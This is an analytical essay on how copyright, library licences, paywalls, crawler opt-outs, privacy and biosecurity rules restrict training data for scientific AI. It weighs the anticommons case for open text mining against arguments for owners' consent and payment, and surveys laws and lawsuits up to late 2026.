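# Data Access Restrictions and the Pace of Beneficial Scientific AI

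## Scientific training data and the barriers to its use

Scientific AI is artificial intelligence used in research. It includes language models that read the literature and help plan experiments, and specialised models that predict, for example, a protein's shape or a compound's properties. Both learn from examples, and the texts or data a model learns from are called its training corpus. In science, these are papers, books, databases and laboratory measurements. Publishers, companies, hospitals and governments control much of this material and restrict its use through copyright, contracts, prices, and privacy and safety rules.

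People who think scientific AI could do a great deal of good disagree about restrictions on its training data. Advocates of open access want researchers to be free to analyse by machine whatever they may lawfully read. Many authors and publishers reply that this should require the owners' permission and that owners should be paid. Biosecurity specialists worry about what a model could do with certain data, whoever owns it, and some of them would keep that data out of most models. A paywall and a biosecurity rule may both keep the same paper out of a model, for unrelated reasons.

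### What the models learn from

Language models are trained on trillions of words, mostly from the web, along with books and journal articles where developers can get them. Specialised models are usually trained on scientific data rather than prose. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, was trained on public databases of protein sequences and on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures. Other models learn from genomes, weather records or the measured properties of materials.

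Copyright covers the text of scientific papers but not facts such as melting points. An owner who wants to keep measurements closed therefore has to rely on secrecy, contract terms or, in the EU, a separate right that protects investment in databases.

Many measurements have only ever appeared inside papers, and someone has to extract them before a specialised model can learn from them. Samberg, a librarian at the University of California, Berkeley, and Hansen, the head of the non-profit Authors Alliance, describe two cases from chemistry. In 2017 chemists trained a tool on 12,000 papers about the synthesis of metal oxides to predict what a given set of conditions would produce. In 2023 another group taught an open-source program, Chemical Data Extractor, to recognise the names, ingredients and synthesis methods of metal-organic frameworks (a class of porous crystals), and published the results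 as an open database. Both projects depended on text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text or data. Rules about the use of articles can therefore also affect access to the data in them.

### Training and retrieval

A model can take in a paper in two ways. One is training, in which the developer copies the documents, converts them into strings of numbers, and adjusts the model's parameters, the internal values that determine its output, until the model predicts the text well. The trained model then works without the documents. It retains what many documents have in common far better than the contents of any single one, although it can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word.

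Retrieval leaves a model's parameters unchanged. When a user asks a question, software finds relevant documents and adds their text to the model's input, and the model uses that text to write its answer. Google's Gemini chatbot uses this method, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, for questions about current events. Scientists need it to draw on a paper published last week, or to find the exact dose in a table, with a reference they can check. Some specialised models rely on both training and retrieval. AlphaFold, for example, looks up related sequences in databases before it predicts a structure.

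A restriction may block only training or only retrieval. A new paywall stops models from retrieving a publisher's articles, but a model already trained on them keeps what it learned. A contract can instead let a researcher show an article to a model but forbid training on it.

### The barriers and whom they bind

Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a paper. The author holds it first and, in much of scholarly publishing, transfers most of the rights to the publisher. Copyright applies to everyone and controls copying. Anyone may use a paper's findings without permission, but a computer must copy the paper to analyse it, and most of the legal argument over AI training is about whether that copy falls under an exception.

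Publishers and database hosts add paywalls, passwords and limits on bulk downloading. These block anyone without a subscription and can block subscribers who use software to download quickly. They also have legal effect, because the copyright exceptions for text and data mining in the EU, the United Kingdom and Singapore cover only material that the user can lawfully access. Free-to-read articles, now a large share of new papers, have no paywall, but copyright still restricts their reuse unless they carry an open licence.

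A website's robots.txt file is a weaker barrier. It lists which parts of the site each crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, may visit. No law requires crawlers to respect it, according to BetaKit's *Academics, nonprofits caught in middle of data consent fight*, although in the EU a machine-readable refusal can have legal force. In the best-known count of such refusals, from 2024, the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits training data, examined 14,000 web domains behind three widely used corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Between April 2023 and April 2024, site owners placed AI-specific restrictions on 5% of the data in these corpora and on 25% of the data from the most critical sources. Restrictions in terms of service, which courts can enforce, were more widespread, with 45 to 55% of the websites limiting what others could do with their data. Owners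 restricted OpenAI's crawlers most often (25.9% of the data, presumably again from the critical sources) and those of the Canadian company Cohere least often (4.9%).

Those figures are more than two years old and describe the general web, where news sites, periodicals and social media led the closures, so they bear on science mostly indirectly. Shayne Longpre, who led the study, told BetaKit that smaller companies, web archives, academics and non-profits suffer most, because the largest developers can buy licences or build stronger crawlers. Site owners can also use robots.txt only to block particular crawlers, not particular uses. An owner who objects to commercial training but welcomes scholars may therefore block Common Crawl, a web archive on which academics rely heavily, to keep AI companies from using its copies. Roxana Sultan of the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research body, was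 less worried, because developers can mix openly licensed data with synthetic data they generate themselves. That approach works better for general prose than for experimental results, which developers can simulate only where the underlying theory is good.

Privacy controls protect the people whom the data describe, mainly in health records and human genomes. Data-protection law, ethics committees and the terms of patients' consent restrict what the holder of the records can do, and the holder passes these restrictions on to researchers. A researcher typically applies to a data access committee and signs an agreement, and may have to work inside a secure computing system without taking a copy of the data. The agreement can allow the researcher to train a model but not release it, because the model may reveal details about individuals.

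Safety withholding restricts access to data because its content could be dangerous. An AI developer may leave certain papers or virus genomes out of a training corpus, or the people who run a database may release dangerous records only to vetted users. A developer's decision applies only to that developer unless a government or funder imposes the same rule on the rest of the field.

Licence fees and contract terms usually arrive together, and university researchers meet them through their library.

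### Library contracts in the United States

A university library signs a licence with each publisher, and the licence governs everyone who gets access through it. The University of California's libraries spend more than $60 million a year on such licences at the system level, not counting those that individual campuses buy.

Fair use, a flexible exception in US copyright law, lets people copy without permission for purposes such as research if the circumstances justify it. But it is a defence only against copyright claims, so a researcher who has agreed not to mine a publisher's articles breaks that agreement by mining them, even if the copying would otherwise have been lawful. Librarians call this contractual override. Publishers often charge libraries extra for the right to do what the statute already permits, according to the University of California, and when a library cannot pay, the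 vendor may approach research teams directly, at prices that can reach tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Samberg and Hansen analyze a clause that one commercial publisher proposed. The first part bars the university and its scholars from developing or improving any AI tool that outsiders can use. The second part lets scholars put only "limited portions" of the content into third-party AI tools, for research and in a closed environment, and bars anyone from training or fine-tuning those tools on it. Under these terms, a chemist could still train the university's own tool on the content, as long as outsiders couldn't use it.

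The chemists of 2017 could not have released their metal-oxide tool under this clause. The metal-organic framework project could not have started, because its first step was to train a program that other people had written. The same is true of a 2019 study that traced ideas of social class through several million books spanning a century. It used Word2Vec and GloVe, programs that represent words as numbers so that related words lie close together. Samberg and Hansen say that these tools cannot reproduce the works they learned from. The two are campaigners on this question, and they test the clause on projects that went ahead under other terms. Their examples show what the wording would prohibit, but not how many libraries have signed such wording or how many projects it has stopped.

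The University of California calls some of publishers' reasons for restricting AI use understandable. Publishers fear that researchers will leak paywalled articles and that someone will use the articles to build a competing product. The university replies that existing licence terms already prohibit both, and that a narrower clause would be enough. This clause would allow AI use provided that it creates no competing or commercial product for outsiders, does not disrupt the service and does not redistribute the content. That seems right about leaks, but competition is harder to address. A freely released tool that answers chemistry questions from journal articles might well compete with one that the publisher hopes to sell, and Samberg and Hansen themselves suspect that publishers want to keep that market.

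### The law in late 2026

The same publishers accept text and data mining for research in Europe, where the law voids contract terms that forbid it. National rules differ on whether contracts can forbid this mining and whether companies, as well as universities, may do it.

| Rule | Who may copy works for analysis | Can the owner opt out? | Can a contract remove the right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU copyright directive, Article 3 | Research organisations and heritage institutions, for scientific research | No | No |
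| EU copyright directive, Article 4 | Anyone, for any purpose | Yes | Yes |
| US fair use | Anyone, if the use is fair on its facts | No | Yes |
| UK Copyright Act, section 29A | Anyone, for non-commercial research | No | No |
| Japanese Copyright Act, Article 30-4 | Anyone, including companies | No, but the exception ends at unreasonable harm to the owner | Unsettled |
| Singapore Copyright Act, section 244 | Anyone, including companies | No | No |

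Article 3 of the EU directive, the research exception, covers only the researcher's own analysis. *Copyright & Licensing*, a guide for European research libraries (Fenlon and Rehbinder, 2024), gives the example of a team that lawfully builds a corpus of newspaper articles and then wants to run it through a free online AI service whose terms let the provider keep the input and train on it. The team cannot accept those terms because Article 3 does not allow it to license other people's articles to a company. It needs a paid service that keeps the data on the university's network. The guide also advises libraries that sign contracts under US law to include a clause saying that the mandatory European exceptions still apply.

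A company that trains a commercial model relies on Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive, which lets the copyright owner refuse, in machine-readable form if the work is online. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to respect these refusals and publish a summary of their training content, wherever they did the training (Kochetkov, 2025, *Who Owns the Knowledge?*).

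The EU's highest court has yet to rule on whether Article 4 covers the training of language models. One of its Advocates General, Szpunar (2026), advised it on 3 November 2026 in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, a case that a Hungarian web publisher brought over the Gemini chatbot. Szpunar considered the training question hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, and addressed it only for completeness. His view was that developers may, as a general rule, train on protected works under the mining exception, according to the press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

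The opinion is less favourable to retrieval than to training, whereas the American library clause allows a little retrieval and forbids most training. Under the opinion, a chatbot that fetches a press article may infringe the publisher's right if it bypassed a paywall or similar block, or if its answer follows the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Repeating the facts is allowed. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers consent to such reuse by putting articles online for free. The judges need not follow the opinion, and its section on retrieval concerns a special right of press publishers that the directive does not extend to scientific journals. A court could apply the same reasoning to ordinary copyright in journal articles, but the opinion does not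 do so.

The United Kingdom never adopted the directive. Its own exception dates from 2014 and helps university scientists, but not companies or university teams whose work is meant for a commercial product. In December 2025 the government was still weighing four options and preferred a mining exception for all purposes with an opt-out, much like Article 4. Kochetkov reports that its consultation had received more than 11,500 responses, of which 88% favoured compulsory licensing and 3% the government's plan. These figures are better evidence of organised opposition than of public opinion, because respondents chose to answer and rights holders had the strongest reason to do so, though Kochetkov sees something like a public mandate in them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not change the substance of the law, but it required the government to report to Parliament by 18 March 2026.

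Japan and Singapore have broader copyright exceptions for data analysis. Japan amended its law in 2018 to let companies and universities use works for data analysis and other purposes that don't involve enjoying what the work expresses. The exception doesn't cover uses that unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database that the owner sells for data analysis, and some scientific databases are sold for that purpose. Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 requires users to have lawful access to the works and lets them share their copies only to verify results or for joint research.

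In the United States, judges decide fair use case by case. They weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original, and they favour "transformative" uses, which serve a new purpose. Two district judges in California ruled on training language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as described in Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found the training highly transformative, so the thirteen authors suing Meta needed strong proof of market harm to win, and the record contained none, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). Both judges limited their rulings to the facts before them, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*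 stresses.

The first appeals court to rule reached the opposite conclusion, though the system was not a language model of this kind. ROSS Intelligence had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions, which are free for anyone to use. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to teach it which passages answered which questions, and they took many of the questions from headnotes, the short editorial summaries in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database. On 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (opinion by Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that copying 2,243 headnotes was not fair use. ROSS had argued that its users never saw a headnote. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court replied that both products helped people find law and that ROSS meant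 to replace Westlaw. ROSS could have written its questions from some ten million free opinions, but chose the headnotes because they were quicker: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

The ROSS ruling matters for science because ROSS's system did not generate text. The University of California bases its case for research mining on earlier rulings, including the one on Google Books, that allowed whole works to be copied for analysis when the results did not replace the originals. After ROSS, a tool that displays none of the copied text can still fail the fair use test if it competes with the copyright owner. A university chemist probably has a stronger case, because the work is not meant to replace the journal and, where synthesis conditions appear only in the papers, copying is closer to a necessity than a convenience. That case would weaken if publishers sold their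 own extraction tools and the university released a competing one.

The ruling binds federal courts in only three states and the US Virgin Islands. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan will soon consider whether OpenAI's training was fair use. The combined suits, brought by authors and news publishers, have drawn 56 briefs from outside groups. Even if OpenAI wins, a university whose library licence forbids training would still have to comply with that licence.

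## The argument that scattered ownership slows scientific AI

A restrictive library licence keeps scientists from using one publisher's articles, but advocates of open access worry more about the combined effect of many such restrictions. A team that wants to analyse a whole field by machine may need permission from dozens or thousands of owners, any of whom can refuse, ask for money or fail to answer. The advocates' economic argument comes from a debate about patents in the late 1990s, which showed that a resource with too many owners can go largely unused even if each owner behaves sensibly.

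### The anticommons and the patent thicket

The legal scholar Michael Heller described the problem in a 1998 article about Moscow after communism. Several agencies and individuals held rights over each shop, and any of them could block its use, so shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Heller called this an anticommons, a resource that people underuse because each of its many owners can keep the others out. It is the opposite of a commons, such as a fishing ground, which people overuse because nobody can keep anyone else out.

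A few months later Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg, a patent scholar, applied the idea to biomedical research in the journal *Science*. They were concerned with "upstream" patents, which cover genes, laboratory techniques and other early discoveries that later work depends on. They saw two ways these patents could hold up new medicines. Rights might be so fragmented that a company needed licences from many owners to develop one product. Or the owner of a research tool might license it only in return for rights in whatever the user later discovered, such as a royalty on sales. Several of these "reach-through" licences could pile up claims on a drug before it existed. The American library clause that bars scholars from releasing AI tools is somewhat like a reach-through licence, since it covers the articles but restricts what a chemist builds from them.

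*Of Mice and Men* (Shiu, 2009) argues that the feared anticommons in biotechnology never arrived, but also gives an example of how one could have. The drug imatinib treats a blood cancer that begins when a piece of one chromosome fuses with another. The fusion could have affected several genes, and only one turned out to matter. If different firms had patented all the candidates, researchers would have needed rights to every one of them to find out which mattered. Shiu argues more generally that a complete collection of knowledge in an area has great value, while the value of an incomplete one is hard to predict.

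Economists call inputs complements if a user needs them together. *Navigating the Patent Thicket* (Shapiro, 2001) applies this idea to industries such as semiconductors, where a single product may infringe hundreds of patents. A patent thicket is a set of overlapping patents, held by different owners, that a firm must license before it can sell a product. Shapiro also describes a timing problem called hold-up. A manufacturer that learns of a patent early enough can often design around it cheaply, but once the factory is running, the patent's owner can demand a much higher licence fee. AI developers are exposed to a similar risk because they cannot easily remove one book from a finished model.

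Shapiro was not very worried about basic research, where the "royalty" for using someone's work is often just a citation. Advocates of open access would say that machine analysis has changed this. A scientist can read and cite a paper without owing the publisher anything further, but may need a licence to analyse it with software.

### How separate owners price and bargain

The pricing theory goes back to 1838, when the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot considered brass makers who had to buy copper from one monopolist and zinc from another. He showed that brass would cost more than if a single firm sold both metals. The two monopolists together would also earn less than that single firm.

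The same reasoning works for data. Suppose that research projects differ in value, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that each project needs access to *n* databases with *n* different owners. Supplying access costs the owners nothing. If their fees add up to a total price *P*, only projects worth more than *P* go ahead, so the share that goes ahead is 1 − *P*. An owner who charges a fee *p* earns *p*(1 − *P*). Raising the fee slightly brings in a little more from each of the 1 − *P* projects that stay, and loses the whole fee *p* on each project that drops out. The owner does best where the gain and the loss are equal:

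*p* = 1 − *P*

All *n* owners face the same choice. Adding up their fees gives *P* = *n*(1 − *P*), and therefore:

total price *P* = *n*/(*n* + 1)

share of projects that go ahead = 1/(*n* + 1)

| Owners | Total price | Projects that go ahead | Owners' combined income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.09 |

If access were free, every project would go ahead. A single owner of all the databases would price out half the projects, while nine separate owners would price out nine in ten and together earn little more than a third as much. An owner who raises a fee also drives away customers of the other eight, and has no reason to care about their losses. Shapiro proves more generally that *N* independent owners add *N* times the monopoly markup for a given sensitivity of buyers to price. In the example, the price rises less than ninefold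 because buyers become more sensitive as it climbs.

Owners may also fail to agree on any price. Suppose a project needs 50 permissions and each owner independently has a 98% chance of agreeing. The chance that all 50 agree is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Assuming independence makes this estimate too low, since publishers often follow one another's policies and may all agree together. But the example also leaves out strategic bargaining, in which the last owner approached knows that the other 49 licences are useless without the fiftieth and can ask for a high price.

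The economist Paul David extended the theory to scientific databases in *Mitigating 'anticommons' harms to research in science and technology* (2011). David distinguishes the cost of finding the owners, the cost of negotiating with them, and the excess price that results when they set their fees separately. Specialised agents could reduce the first two, but not the excess price, which David regards as the core of the problem. In David's model, researchers with a fixed budget search several databases and combine what they find with their own experiments. Even if the databases can partly replace one another, separate pricing leaves the researchers with less information, and the loss grows with the number of databases they need.

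Exploratory science suffers most in this model, because it searches widely without knowing where the answer lies. A company developing a known product needs less data and spends most of its money on other things. Training a specialised AI model on many collections of measurements is much closer to exploratory science. David also reports that Graham Cameron of the European Bioinformatics Institute said in 2001 that nobody could have built the institute's linked databases under the access restrictions that had since become normal in the field. However, the model assumes that every owner charges whatever brings in the most revenue, and many of the most important biological databases are free, including the Protein Data Bank, on which AlphaFold depended.

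### The case for open mining

Dennis Crouch (2025), in *Copyright Thicket and President Trump's AI Training Data Solution*, applies the argument to training corpora. President Trump had just told an AI summit that paying for every article was "not doable". Crouch, a patent law professor, calls the obstacle a copyright thicket and thinks it could be worse than a patent thicket, because patents last about 20 years and usually stay with one company, while copyrights last for generations and change hands several times, often without any record of the new owner.

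Finding the owners can be hard even when a law requires it. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made this argument in June 2026 against a California bill that would require developers to list the registered works they train on. He wrote in Techdirt that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works, and that software companies can register code without showing it to the public. He expects that only the largest AI companies could bear the burden of complying.

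Benjamin White (2025) applies the argument most directly to science in *The UK's copyright laws will hobble its AI ambitions*. White, a former head of intellectual property at the British Library, points out that scientific facts are free of copyright but mostly reach the public inside copyrighted "wrappers" such as articles and books. A British company that wants software to extract the facts must get each publisher's permission, even though it does not want to reproduce the articles or compete with them. White says that university researchers, despite their copyright exception, would also need permission for everything they used if they shared the resulting data with a company.

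White's example is AstraZeneca, which developed a Covid vaccine with Oxford University. Under UK law, its scientists could have read tens of thousands of relevant papers on screen but would have needed every publisher's agreement before a program could analyse them. The example illustrates the burden well but is not evidence of a delay, since Britain authorised the vaccine before the end of 2020 and White does not identify any step that copyright slowed down.

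If getting permission takes this much work, the advocates expect science to lose time, as some projects wait for lawyers to negotiate and others start with less suitable papers. They also expect narrower corpora, since developers will use the data they can get rather than the data that would teach a model most. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) cites research showing that owners are more likely to withhold more valuable content. Macpherson and Tumadóttir work for Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, which campaign for open access to information. They blame AI companies as well as owners, because some companies sign exclusive data deals and ignore websites' access rules.

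The need to negotiate licences may also shut out smaller organisations. A licence costs roughly the same to negotiate for a university laboratory as for a large company, so the laboratory is far less able to afford it. Peukert (2025), in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access*, predicts that unless owners offer their data on equal terms, both AI and publishing will end up with fewer firms. White argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, could let British universities and small firms build specialised tools for medicine or farming without training a large model themselves. They could do this only if they were allowed to use the specialist literature. White adds that Stability AI and Common Crawl already process their data in the United States because the law there is more favourable.

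American academics have a different complaint. Authors Alliance's *Restricting Innovation* (2024) counts more than forty countries that expressly reserve mining and AI training rights for research institutions, while American universities can lose theirs through a library contract. In *The Third Enclosure Movement*, a preliminary abstract, Sonia Katyal, Morten and Dean see researchers as bystanders in a fight between AI companies and content owners. In their account, the companies train on public material but keep their own data secret, the owners respond with paywalls and restrictive terms, and scholars then face overlapping licences for material they used to consult freely.

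Advocates differ over how far the right to mine should go. Under the most open version, anyone who may lawfully read a work may also analyse it by machine for any purpose, and copyright applies only if the output copies the original. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, thinks this rule would do most for economic growth but accepts the European opt-out as a compromise. Biga mainly objects to requiring developers to get a licence for every item.

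Publishers and other content companies answer that large AI companies have already signed licences worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so permission must be workable. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar, thinks this misreads the deals. In several of them, the AI company is buying reliable live access to content for retrieval, not permission to train, and one seller, Reddit, does not own the copyright in its users' posts. The distinction also matters in the long run, because owners could start selling a separate permission for each use. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) compares this with television, where a producer who cleared a song for broadcast might have no right to include it on a DVD or a streaming service. This made some films about the American civil rights movement hard to see.

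### Whether a corpus can do without an owner

One weakness of the comparison with patents is that the owner of an essential patent can stop a product, whereas a developer refused access to a thousand papers can usually train a model on the rest. Shapiro says in a note that a thicket is far less of a problem where a manufacturer can choose among designs that different owners control, because the owners then have to compete. In the bargaining example, if a developer needs agreement from any 45 of the 50 owners instead of all of them, the chance of success rises from 36% to more than 99.9%.

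One scientific paper can also substitute for another more easily than one patented invention can. A patent owner can stop even someone who made the same invention independently from using it. A journal publisher has no claim on the finding, so abstracts, reviews, textbooks and later papers can restate it, and a language model can learn it from any of them. David, who considers the anticommons a serious danger to research, accepts that texts are more likely to be substitutes than patents or scientific data are. The argument is therefore stronger for a model trained on measurements than for one that learns general chemistry from articles.

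Ownership of the scientific literature is also less scattered than the advocates sometimes suggest. Researchers commonly transfer their rights to a publisher, so a developer could cover much of a field by dealing with a few large companies. The picture of millions of separate permissions fits the open web better, since almost everyone who posts something there owns a copyright. A publisher that dominates a field is hard to leave out, but its power is that of an ordinary monopolist, which belongs in the top row of the table, not the bottom one. Many complaints about the price of journal access are about this kind of market power, and they would remain even if every small publisher gave its articles away.

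Scientists do need nearly all the relevant papers for some tasks. A systematic review combines the results of all the studies of a question, such as every trial of a drug. If the trials behind paywalls differ from the free ones, an AI tool that reads only the free ones can give a confident but wrong answer, and adding more free papers does not correct the bias. A rare disease may have only thirty published cases worldwide, ten of them in one publisher's journals. Retrieval can also depend on a single paper if no other paper reports the measurement a scientist wants.

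Advocates say the argument also holds for ordinary training, where any single paper is dispensable. If a paper would add 50 cents' worth of value to a model, but finding its owner and agreeing a fee would take $20 of staff time, the developer will skip it, although the owner might gladly have taken ten cents. Across a million such papers, the corpus loses a great deal even though no owner has refused. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), which examines whether software agents could bargain over copyright on people's behalf, concedes that such bargaining may be weakest here, where developers want vast and replaceable datasets in which each contribution is worth almost nothing. This version of the argument does not depend on any owner having the power to block a model, and it is the one that best fits language models.

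How much a model loses in this way depends on what it would have learned from the missing papers. Fagan (2026) therefore asks at what point, under any licensing rule, lost content begins to harm a model's performance. Even real damage to science may be hard to observe. David points out that researchers who foresee trouble over access will choose another question or method before they apply for funding, so they leave no abandoned project to count. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, and advocates who rely on it need some other sign of the loss, such as fewer projects in fields where access is difficult.

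Even at its strongest, the anticommons argument is an objection to separate ownership, not to payment. In the table, moving from nine owners to one raises the share of projects that go ahead from 10% to 50%, and the owners earn more. When the inputs are complements, both developers and owners can gain from a joint licence, whereas Biga describes data access as a trade-off in which developers gain what owners lose. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright infringement in AI training, applies the word anticommons to negotiations with millions of creators and proposes clearing houses that would charge developers one standard fee and divide it among the authors. Crouch also favours collective licensing, although the US Copyright Office declined to endorse a compulsory scheme without evidence that the market had failed.

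David doubts that societies like those that collect music royalties would work for research. They sell rights for known uses, such as radio play, but a database is hard to price because nobody can say in advance what it will be good for. Some of these societies have also abused their position as the only seller. For data from publicly funded projects, David would rather have the universities and institutes that own the rights agree to license them on common terms, so that a researcher could use all the pooled data without bargaining with each owner.

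## The argument for owners' consent and payment

David's pooled licences would leave owners in control of their data but make permission easier to get. Many authors and publishers believe owners should have this control. They argue that payment supports the work future models will learn from, that authors should decide how others use their writing, and that licensed text is better than scraped text. Some scientists who aren't fond of publishers also argue that AI companies are turning a shared resource into private wealth.

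### Payment and the supply of papers

The usual economic case for copyright, as summarised in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*, is that nobody would invest in costly and uncertain creative work without exclusive rights in the result. AI adds to the problem of copying because a chatbot can answer questions that would have sent readers to the source. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, whose traffic fell significantly after chatbots arrived, as users took answers from the models instead of helping to write them. The paper also cites a field experiment in which Google's AI summaries drew visitors away from the publishers whose pages they summarised.

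Stack Overflow's contributors worked for free, and so do most scientists when they write for journals. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models*, which deals with models trained on scientific literature, raises the objection to compensation schemes that researchers seldom earn anything directly from their papers. A chemist publishes to get a job, a grant or a reputation, and would keep publishing whether or not an AI company paid the journal. The incentive argument therefore mostly fails in science when applied to authors.

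The argument for consent and payment is stronger when it rests on the work done after a chemist submits a manuscript. Editors find reviewers, look for manipulated images and invented references, and issue corrections and retractions. Database curators do similar work on measurements. Reviewers are usually unpaid, but editors and curators are usually paid, and at a subscription journal their salaries depend on libraries continuing to subscribe. If scientists can get what they need from an AI tool trained on the articles, some libraries will cancel their subscriptions.

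The checking is also becoming more necessary, since future models will learn from any unreliable work it misses. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, cites a count of more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles from 2025, and notes that Wikipedia and a major preprint server have tightened their rules to cope with machine-written submissions.

The incentive argument is strongest for subscription journals with thin margins and for databases that depend on access fees. Taylor & Francis, one of the largest academic publishers, made an operating profit of £246 million on revenue of £670 million in 2025, a margin of 37%, according to Clarke & Esposito's *Separation* (2026). A publisher in that position could lose a good deal of income before it had to dismiss editors, though it might choose to dismiss them sooner. A small scientific society that funds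 its journal from subscriptions has less to spare. Open-access journals that charge authors or their funders collect the fee before anyone reads the paper, so they lose little when people use a chatbot instead of reading it.

Payment may also change what publishers try to sell. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models an online platform that sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, alongside an AI system trained on both. If the platform does not pay for training data, it has to keep both creators selling, because a creator without sales will leave and withdraw her data. If it does pay, it can raise the price of the creators' work and let the AI take all of the weaker creator's customers, since she will stay as a supplier of data. The AI system has the same quality and price in both cases. With payment, creators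 earn more and the total gain across all parties rises, but consumers are worse off.

Luo and colleagues are writing about stock-photo sites. A publisher that runs an AI research tool on its own journals is in a somewhat similar position, and licence income could give it less reason to keep the articles themselves affordable. Future models would still get the new papers they need, but human readers might pay more for them.

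Fagan sensibly limits extra protection to cases where owners of valuable material are likely to withdraw it and ordinary bargaining will not prevent that. Scientists can hardly stop publishing, but publishers and database hosts can close their sites to crawlers, and some already have.

### Consent and the scientific commons

Authors may object to a use of their work even when it costs them nothing. Williams, who works at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, compares AI training with a film about Sherlock Holmes. The film's producer might consult Arthur Conan Doyle's estate, if only as a courtesy, but no company can ask everyone who has written something on the internet. Courts may well decide that the law doesn't require permission, but Williams argues that what is legal can still be unjust, and expects many contributors to resources such as Wikipedia to feel that way.

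*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* would give this objection legal force through a "learnright", an exclusive right to license AI training on one's work. The proposal assumes that AI systems process information so much faster and more cheaply than people that the rules for human readers are no longer suitable. Kochetkov suggests a smaller change, a "no train" term that authors could add to an open licence, but doubts that anyone could enforce it while developers keep their training data secret.

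In science it is often unclear whose consent should count. When an author has transferred a paper's copyright to a journal, the publisher, not the author, decides whether a company may train on it. Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo (2026), in *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI*, describe the conflict within the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some of its researchers want to train models on scholarly texts, and its librarians try to secure that access. Its publishing units hope to sell content to AI companies, including much that its scholars wrote. Giving copyright owners the right of consent would satisfy the publishing units more reliably than the scholars.

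Williams's complaint is instead about wealth. Between roughly 1600 and 1800, English landowners fenced off land that villagers had shared for grazing animals and gathering firewood, a process known as enclosure. Williams regards the scientific literature as a commons too, because scientists add to it without much direction from markets or managers and everyone draws on it. AI companies draw on it at a scale no film producer could match. Williams cites an estimate that paying people to write the training material would cost more than everything else in building a large model. The companies hope for revenues in the trillions of dollars, while the people who wrote the material have so far received a few billion at most.

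The comparison with enclosure has an obvious problem, because villagers lose a field when it is fenced, whereas a paper remains available after a model has learned from it. Williams accepts that AI companies leave the existing literature in place, but says that enclosure also destroyed the villagers' way of life, and that AI could do the same to science. Machine-written submissions exhaust the volunteers who review them, and scientists would no longer control a literature that machines write faster than people can read.

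Williams also considers the reply that AI companies give something back, including new mathematical results, and so resemble firms that sell fertiliser to farmers. Williams answers that, unlike most scholars, these companies seek fortunes. That may be a fair objection to how the gains are divided, but it has little bearing on the pace of science, because a fertiliser company can make large profits and still increase the harvest.

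The enclosure argument also does little to help publishers. Williams says commercial publishers have been trying to enclose science since the days of Robert Maxwell, the British businessman who built a fortune on journals, and have failed mainly because they do not control the researchers who write the papers. Paying Elsevier, the largest of these publishers, would return little to the commons. The argument better supports the rule that free-software programmers wrote into the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use and change the code but requires them to release any derivative work on the same terms. A similar rule for papers would require a company that trains on the literature to release its model, which open-access advocates would like far more than publishers would.

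### The lawsuits

Publishers have meanwhile gone to court. More than a hundred suits over generative AI and copyright are pending, according to *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). Scientific publishers were late to sue, and Elsevier was the first. It joined the novelist Scott Turow and large book publishers such as Hachette and Macmillan in a class action that accuses Meta of disregarding copyright law (Hochstrasser, 2026, *Researchers don't want any settlement between Meta and Elsevier*).

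In July 2026 Elsevier, Hachette, Turow and the textbook publisher Cengage sued Google in federal court in New York. MediaPost's *Hachette, Elsevier Sue Google, Claiming It Used Their Content* (2026) reports that they accuse Google of building its Gemini models on millions of books and articles without permission or payment, and call this "one of the most prolific infringements of copyrighted materials in history." They also allege that Gemini's detailed summaries compete with the originals. The second allegation may prove more important, since ROSS Intelligence lost its case because its product competed with the copyright owner's.

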